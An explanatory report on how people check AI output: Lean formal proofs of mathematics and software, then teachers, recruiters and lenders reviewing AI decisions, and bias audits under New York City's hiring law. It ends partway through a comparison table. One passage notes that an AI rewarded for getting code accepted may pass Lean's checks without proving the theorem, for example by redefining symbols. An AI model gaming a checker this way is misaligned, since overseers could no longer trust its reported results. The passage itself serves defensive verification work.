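In Lean, the statement "1 + 1 = 2" can be proved with "by rfl". Here "rfl" stands for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean defines whole numbers by counting up from 0, so 1 is the number after 0 and 2 is the number after 1. Its definition of addition has two rules. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the number after m to n gives the number after n + m. So 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. Since 1 + 0 is 1, 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2. Both sides are the same, so reflexivity completes the proof. If someone types 3 instead of 2, the two sides differ and Lean reports an error.

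Longer proofs use commands that search for the steps automatically. These commands can contain bugs, and an AI that writes the proof can make mistakes. Neither should let a false theorem through, because Lean breaks the finished proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks each one against fixed rules of logic. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that people can also export the proof and recheck it with other software.

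A reader can conclude less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The original proof may be sound but its translation into code faulty, or the AI may have failed to finish the translation.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that had let specially written code pass off false statements as proved, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, exposed the bug, and the developers issued a fix an hour after the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker had a different bug but not this one, so running both can catch errors that one alone would miss.

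### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error, a mistake between plus and minus, had broken an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

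None of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, puts the share at about a third.)

The withdrawals are weak evidence about whether the code prevents errors. All three stem from a single mistake, and because 55% of the papers had no code, a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those. There may also be errors that nobody has noticed. A better reason to trust the papers with code is that Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and a wrong sign would produce such a step. OpenAI drew the same distinction in its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), where it warned that "some of the unformalized results could have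 issues".

But code that comes with a paper doesn't necessarily prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't even state the main theorem. Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never claimed that the computer had checked the conjecture, though someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it had.

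### Errors in published human proofs

Proof assistants also find mistakes in proofs that people wrote and others reviewed. The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube that leave it looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The hard part is proving that the list is complete, which took about 100 mathematicians more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

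In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work exposed many problems in the published articles. Most were typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 that it calls noteworthy.

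The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) states that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a proof by another route. The classification therefore still holds and is more secure than before.

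Expert readers probably missed some of these errors because they knew the argument well enough to fill in the gaps. A mathematician who knows which condition a theorem needs may assume it without noticing that it is missing from the written proof, much as doctors overlooked wrongly expanded abbreviations in discharge summaries. Lean uses only what is in the code, so it rejects a proof that lacks a necessary condition.

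A proof can also be too long for human reviewers to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a computer had checked it by 10 November 2026.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement in the code, so it cannot detect whether that statement matches the theorem its writers intended.

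Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Xena gives this attempt to state it in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The condition that a, b and c are positive is missing, but the statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

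Suppose someone gave this line to an AI and asked it to prove or disprove Fermat's Last Theorem. The AI could return a disproof that sets a, b and c to 0 and n to 3. Lean would correctly accept it, because it is a valid disproof of the line as written. But it doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem, which is true.

An absurd result like that would at least make people look again. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds and the result is what everyone expected. If the condition on n had been written as "at least 3 and less than 3", no number would meet it. The statement would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

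A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such slips in a two-line statement. Advanced theorems take much more reading, because their statements rest on long chains of definitions. Human experts have checked the definitions in Lean's main library, Mathlib, but the library doesn't cover everything. It took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

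The crucial definitions for Axiom's theorem take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. They include the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. As of November 2026, Xena had not heard of anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and argued that the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code had proved it. The proof is good evidence because if one of the definitions described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and no one could prove the list complete. But a definition that let in too many groups could go unnoticed, since a list that is too long can still contain every simple group.

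People still need to read the 5,600 lines of definitions, which amount to about one line for every 7,700 that the kernel checked.

### Gaps and added assumptions

A proof can also depend on something nobody has proved. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step and fill it in later. If the gap is in the theorem's own proof, Lean shows a warning. If it is in the proof of an earlier result that the theorem uses, the theorem still gets the blue double tick that normally marks a finished proof.

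The Lean manual describes a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every assumption behind a theorem. For a complete proof, the list normally contains at most three names, all standard rules of Lean's logic. The name "sorryAx" means there is a gap somewhere in the proof. An unfamiliar name usually means that the author added an assumption, and the theorem then holds only if that assumption is sound. Anyone who can run Lean can read this list without following the proof.

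The list doesn't reveal every trick. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that a single extra line can redefine the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepts "1 + 0 = 0", because 1 × 0 = 0, and none of the official tools available at the time flagged it. A newer tool, comparator, addresses this by having someone write the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. It then runs the untrusted code in isolation and tests whether the code proves exactly that statement. The manual recommends such precautions when an author may be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The precautions are sensible even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because an AI rewarded in training for getting code accepted may find ways to do so without proving the theorem.

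Comparator can't tell whether the trusted file says what people mean, so someone has to read that too.

### What a non-mathematician can rely on

Lay users can in principle rerun the check themselves, since it takes no mathematical knowledge, but the biggest proofs need equipment few people own. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted an ordinary machine's memory, and Anthropic had to lend a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

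Most people will therefore take someone's word that the code passed. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified. But he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and he doesn't think he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. People without his training can't do this and have always had to take mathematics on authority, but formal verification changes what they have to trust. With the classification, they now need to believe that Lean's kernel works and that someone competent has read the statement, rather than that 100 authors made no fatal mistake in 15,000 pages.

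It helps a lay user to know who has done that reading, apart from whoever produced the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work. For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had systematically compared the code with the paper by mid-November, although Xena had no reason to expect the papers to fail. The comparison matters because AI-written formal mathematics has been wrong before. In May 2026 a paper from Meta claimed to have put 26 textbooks into formal code, but the work turned out to be full of errors.

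The demand for expert reading may soon outgrow the supply. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports putting mathematics into formal code but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Wrong definitions are one possible cause, because later theorems reuse them. A mistake in a definition changes the meaning of everything built on it, and all of those proofs may still pass the computer's check.

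### Software, diagnoses and translations

The same method works outside mathematics, including for some software, if someone can write down precisely what a correct output is. De Moura reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems, quoted in *who watches the watchers*, states that any data smaller than a gigabyte comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many possible files to try.

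An AI agent later ran the program more than 105 million times to look for faults. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the software that the code needs to run. The proof relied on the assumption that this software worked.

The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a program that copied the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. Whoever writes the specification has to include every property that matters, because the kernel doesn't detect omissions.

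A diagnosis has no such specification. Whether a patient has ketoacidosis depends on facts about the patient, some of which nobody may have asked about, and on medical evidence that is often uncertain, so it can't be proved from definitions alone. A hospital could prove a narrower claim, such as that its dose calculator never recommends more than the maximum on an approved chart. But the proof would still hold if the chart were out of date or a nurse had entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and the recommended dose could then be unsafe.

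Translation has the same difficulty, since no formal rule determines when two sentences mean the same thing. Software can test whether every number and unit in the English instructions also appears in the Somali version. That would catch a dose changed from 5 to 50 milligrams, but it would miss "feeding tube" mistranslated as "test tube".

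## Teachers, recruiters and loan officers overseeing AI decisions about people

No formal rule determines who deserves a job or a loan. Schools, employers and banks therefore have professionals review the AI's scores and recommendations. The people affected rarely see enough to check the result. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the others scored, and a student who gets 5 out of 10 may assume the grade is right.

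*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a hiring system that transcribes applicants' video answers and rates each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent, based on 1,000 earlier applicants. The main risk is that it rates people below their real suitability. One suggested measure of success is how well the people hired later perform. Recruiters could use this to spot bad hires but not wrongful rejections, the errors that hurt applicants most, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

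### Teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

Teachers who use AI grading often see themselves as the final check. An engineering teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) says, "I still review and make final grading decisions." This shows that the teacher has the authority to change a mark, but not how many wrong marks the teacher finds.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw student work in their own subject, a list stating which of the student's five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers, for a fair mark of 8, or one, for a fair mark of 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked for the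 teacher's own mark.

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. The table shows the average gap that remained.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Gap if a colleague gave the mark | Gap if an AI gave the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subject and region. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

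When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval runs from a gap 0.63 points smaller with the AI label to a gap 0.41 points larger, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of both versions together, however, the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

The AI label explains only a small part of the problem, because teachers also under-corrected marks they thought a colleague had given. They could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, yet on average they closed only about half of the three-point gap between the given mark and the fair one when the given mark was too harsh, and less when it was too generous.

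These averages don't show what share of teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.38 could mean that 46% of teachers left the mark at 5 and the rest gave 8, or that most teachers gave 6 or 7. Nobody marked the same work without seeing a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much seeing the 5 influenced them. Some teachers may also have thought the five answers deserved different weights, but the effect of the label remained when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

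### Why teachers let harsh AI marks stand

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues conclude that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent and accountable, so teachers were more willing to leave the mark unchanged. A generous mark didn't have this effect. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

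The ratings don't fully support this explanation. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. If they thought the AI was less able than a colleague, it is hard to see how its ability could have made them defer to it more. They also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

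The teachers' general distrust of AI didn't protect students from its harsh grading mistakes. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A teacher can dislike AI grading in general without doubting a particular mark.

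The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. Monash Business School describes most of these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The study's wording is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap.

Each teacher marked only one exercise, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, so they had little reason to take great care. They might be more careful with their own students, but real student work doesn't come with a list of which answers are correct.

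### Noticing an error and correcting it

A reviewer may notice that an output is wrong but lack the authority, time or confidence to change the result that takes effect. The Greek experiment measured only the final mark, which reflects both noticing an error and correcting it. A teacher who changed the harsh 5 to a 6 had probably noticed that the mark was too low, but corrected only a third of the error.

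*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing an AI's errors separately from correcting them. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated the videos on their own. Then they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were planted errors. The analysis covers 26 of these errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

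The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They had some ability to tell wrong scores from right ones (d′ of about 1.1) but leaned towards approval (c of about 0.7). They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The researchers had left out errors that an expert couldn't verify from the video, so ordinary mistakes may be harder to catch.

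The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a faulty score without revising their own.

But leaving a rating unchanged was often the right response. If an expert gives a video 4 for pacing, the AI wrongly gives it 1, and the expert keeps the 4, the AI's error has no effect. Experts gave 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and only about 11 of these moved towards the wrong score. So the planted errors rarely misled even the experts who failed to notice them.

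If the AI's score instead counted unless the expert changed it, the 56% of errors that experts missed would stand, along with any they noticed but didn't correct. Many schools and employers would choose this arrangement because having a professional rate everything first saves no time.

Using the expert's own rating also discards some good advice from the AI. All 12 experts had accepted one video's explanation of cell division as essentially correct before the AI pointed out that it placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. When the experts saw AI scores that the researchers hadn't altered, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. That may overstate the benefit, because the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points, and some of it may have come from rating the videos a second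 time.

In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, some people who had answered correctly switched after seeing the AI's wrong answer. They had been told that the system was 96% accurate, whereas the video experts were told to verify their AI's scores and not to copy them. This may explain part of the difference, though the tasks were also very different.

Reviewers who don't notice errors need better evidence, such as a link to the moment in the video that a score refers to. Reviewers who notice errors but don't correct them need time, authority and an easy way to change the result. A school that stores only final marks can't tell whether its teachers are missing errors or leaving them uncorrected. It could find out by asking teachers to record the mark they give and, separately, whether they agree with the AI's mark.

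### Graders who marked everything again

A reviewer can avoid relying on the AI by doing the whole task again. Most participants did this in the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 12 experienced graders in computer science and psychology. Each received a sample solution and 82 student answers that an AI had marked, and had 20 minutes to check whether the marks were right, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

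Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised they couldn't finish. "You still had to read everything," one said. Several felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary stack of exams and brought back old grading habits.

Grading everything again is a sensible way to find errors because the reviewer forms an independent opinion of each answer, but it takes at least as long as grading without AI. Participants were told to find possible errors but not how many they could acceptably miss, so they could reasonably think they had to check everything.

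After discussing the task, they suggested checking only some of the answers, and each way of choosing them would miss different errors:

- Checking answers with full marks would find undeserved points. One participant who tried this felt bad about only ever taking points away from students.
- Checking students who had narrowly failed would protect them from the most harmful mistakes, but leave other wrong marks in place.
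- Starting with the marks that the AI was least confident about would miss its confident mistakes.

A random sample would miss most individual errors too, but it would show how common they are. If grading an answer takes a minute, a teacher could grade about a quarter of the 82 answers in 20 minutes. A high error rate in that sample would be a reason to stop using the AI's marks until someone had regraded the rest.

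The participants also designed screens for the task. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, so that graders wouldn't feel obliged to judge each one. One of these groups also added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders. Faas and colleagues wanted to make oversight less tedious as well as more effective, but didn't measure whether any of the designs helped graders find more errors. Without an accept button, graders could find fewer errors, because it would be easier to finish without looking at most of the answers.

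### Choosing applicants with a fair or a discriminatory system

A teacher marking an exam can compare an answer with a sample solution, but a recruiter choosing between two plausible applicants has no such reference. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single choice. An employer may have good reasons to pick one man over one woman, so bias shows only if men keep winning such comparisons.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied such choices in a large experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They solved as many simple sums as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points that grew to 300 and they were free to keep all 300. On average, they solved 61 sums and chose to repay 108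 points.

The researchers then trained AI systems to predict these results from an applicant's age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire they called an interview. The discriminatory systems also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair systems left out both characteristics.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly gave 477 a discriminatory AI system and 474 a fair one, while the other 460 worked without AI. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower they chose had repaid more. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers also told them whether relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

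### How often professionals followed the advice

The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory systems equally often, mainly because they paid little attention to either. Even when a system graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades.

They also rated the two kinds of system as equally fair, although the researchers had explained the difference. Telling people that a system may discriminate evidently isn't enough to make them treat its advice differently. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI didn't follow it more often than others did, so an employer can't measure oversight by asking staff how they use a system.

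Ignoring the advice cost them money. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| System | Result of chosen applicants | Result of recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, discriminatory | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Hiring, discriminatory | 59.9 sums solved | 64.8 sums solved |
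| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums solved | 61.2 sums solved |

Professionals without AI chose applicants who repaid 109.1 points or solved 59.1 sums, no better than picking at random. The AI systems' advice might be less valuable in practice, because the researchers had trained the systems on the same 528 applicants. Following the discriminatory systems would have earned more than following the fair ones, which gives a profit-minded employer a reason to prefer the discriminatory systems.

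Other recruiters seem to rely on AI too much. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting at the Danish job site Jobindex, cites earlier evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a better one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. The professionals in the Commission's experiment may have been more sceptical because the task was unusual, as few recruiters would expect age and income to predict how fast someone adds up numbers.

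### Where the bias came from

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women, but German professionals still favoured German applicants.

The discriminatory system shifted choices towards men and Germans. Italian professionals, who hadn't favoured either nationality without AI, now favoured Germans. The published accounts differ on gender. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says the system created a bias against women, but the detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals.

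The fair system gave no grade for either gender or nationality, so that omission alone can't explain why only one of the biases disappeared. The professionals may have held their preferences about gender less firmly. They had rated gender the least important characteristic when asked beforehand which ones mattered to them.

Sixty percent of them had also said they preferred German applicants, and 51% had said they preferred men. People tended to favour their own nationality. The more strongly someone preferred a group, the more often they chose its members, and this link was about as strong with either kind of AI as without AI.

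That result eases the worry that accurate advice from a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues give the example of an employer who prefers men and will hire a man unless the woman's work would score at least two points higher. Suppose the woman would score 7 and the man 6. With a perfectly accurate AI, the employer sees the one-point difference and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge the woman as an 8 and the man as a 5, and hire the woman. The experiment showed no sign that AI strengthened preferences in this way, but the participants barely followed the advice, so they couldn't have used it very precisely.

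A lender who overrules an AI can also make the outcome less fair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines credit systems that attach a warning to uncertain predictions and leave the decision to a person. If a prediction is uncertain because the system has little data on people like the applicant, a lender who knows more may rightly approve a loan that the system would have refused. But the lender may also refuse someone the system rated a good risk. If this happens more often to a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, its members end up worse off than if the system had decided alone. Some lenders recognise when the system lacks data and make more accurate and fairer decisions than it does, but nobody knows how to identify these lenders in advance.

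### What the professionals said in interviews

The Commission's researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and had them try a simulated version of the task while thinking aloud. Most were positive about using AI at work, especially to process data. They were more reluctant to let it guide important decisions, and thought they were better than the AI at judging motivation and other personal qualities. They also said they considered how an applicant's characteristics fit together, while the AI just added them up. That was partly a misunderstanding, because the systems could combine characteristics but the on-screen explanations only listed them.

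When fairness conflicted with the employer's interests, the professionals generally put the employer first. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. Training such people to recognise bias wouldn't be enough, because they may notice discrimination and still not correct it. The employer would also have to make clear that it wants staff to reject discriminatory recommendations even if that costs money.

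The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. One loan adviser said that staff can depart from its recommendation if they have a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer. Asking for reasons discourages people from overruling good advice on a whim. But if they need no reasons to accept the advice, accepting bad advice also becomes easier than overruling it.

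They also complained that they seldom found out whether a decision had been right. A bank can at least tell its staff which borrowers repaid, though not whether the people it refused would have. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

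Gaudeul and colleagues also want organisations to review the decisions in which staff overrule the AI. Such a review could reveal a manager who keeps rejecting Italians whom the system recommended, but it would miss discriminatory recommendations that staff accepted, much as Northwell's review of disagreements missed any clots that both the radiologists and the AI overlooked. They therefore recommend monitoring the final decisions as well.

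Detecting a small bias takes many decisions. Suppose a manager chooses the German applicant in 55% of comparisons with equally good Italians. In 12 comparisons, the manager would choose between six and seven Germans on average, while an unbiased manager would choose six. An employer would need nearly 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No one could see it by reviewing applications one at a time, so organisations use bias audits, which are statistical tests that compare results across groups.

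## Methods for managing AI bias compared with methods for catching errors

The simplest bias audit compares how often a system selects people from different groups. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for interview. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage.

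Each decision may look reasonable on its own. The tool would have had to recommend ten more women to reach a ratio of 0.8, but the figures don't show which ten of the 70 women it rejected. The ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because a larger share of the men may have been qualified.

### What to compare between groups

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe three common measures of fairness:

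- Demographic parity means that the system selects the same share of each group.
- Equality of opportunity means that it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group.
- Equality of odds means that it also selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

These measures can conflict. If exactly 50 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified, and the tool picked those 80 people, it would satisfy both kinds of equality. But it would fail demographic parity, which the employer could achieve only by adding unqualified women or dropping qualified men.

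An auditor can test demographic parity without ground truth, by counting how many people in each group were selected. The other two measures require knowing who was qualified, and employers rarely learn this about people they rejected. Their records may also be biased. If managers had underrated women for years, a tool that agreed perfectly with their ratings would look fair by both measures.

### Changing the data, the model or the threshold

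A developer who finds a disparity can try to fix the training data by adding examples from under-represented groups or correcting past decisions that were wrong. Deleting gender or ethnicity is not enough, because other details, such as a postcode or a career break, can stand in for them.

Daish and colleagues balanced a dataset more radically. They took Florida records that journalists had used to investigate COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They turned each criminal history into four, for a white woman, a white man, a Black woman and a Black man. All four had the same outcome, so race and sex no longer predicted reoffending. The researchers wanted fair cases for an experiment, but a developer could balance training data the same way. Most people in such a dataset are invented, though, so a model trained on it may predict less accurately for real people.

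Developers can also constrain the model during training. Training normally adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible. A simple fairness constraint adds a penalty for gaps between groups, so that training minimises

error rate + λ × gap

where λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts. Imagine that one version of a model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 8 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 2 points. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 10.8 and 11.2, so training favours the more accurate version. With λ at 0.5, they are 14 and 12, and it favours the fairer one. The mathematics can't determine the right λ, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

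The third option leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the decision threshold. If the hiring tool recommends everyone who scores at least 70, lowering the threshold to 65 for women might raise the number of women it recommends from 30 to 40, and the ratio to 0.8. This takes little work and is easy to reverse. But a man and a woman who both score 67 would get different results, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race or sex.

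All these methods depend on knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, which makes some biases hard to measure. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments published in July 2026 extend the exception to developers and users of all AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary and is subject to safeguards. The extension doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

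### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants of the tool's use.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains what an audit contains. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using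 the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. That exemption is hard to justify, because in the European Commission's experiment a discriminatory system shifted professionals' choices even though they paid little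 attention to its advice.

Employers may also have good financial reasons not to publish their audits. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year, but *Null Compliance* notes that discrimination claims can cost far more, and a published audit could provide evidence for such a claim.

### What the published audits leave out

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reports that nearly all the ratios in its smaller sample were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

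In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most-selected group. The impact ratio would be 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants, whose race was unknown, were also all Black. If the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate would be 40 out of 150, for a ratio of 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

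Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

An audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it, because the law lets auditors pool results from several employers. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about how the tool treats real applicants.

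For scoring tools, comparing groups at the median can miss a larger gap among the people who get interviews. If two equally large groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the impact ratio is about 0.82 at the median. It is about 0.64 if the employer interviews only the top 10%, so the employer's selections would fail the four-fifths rule even though the published audit passed it.

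### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to know that a tool was biased, and may not even know that the employer used one.

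The department reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught at most 6% of the problems, a lower rate than most of the human reviewers achieved in experiments. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

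The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department's overall enforcement had become more aggressive under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. Tougher enforcement could help with hiring tools too, but only if the department's reviewers get better at recognising faulty audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

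### The two approaches side by side

| | Managing AI bias | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | Many results, compared by group | One output at a time |
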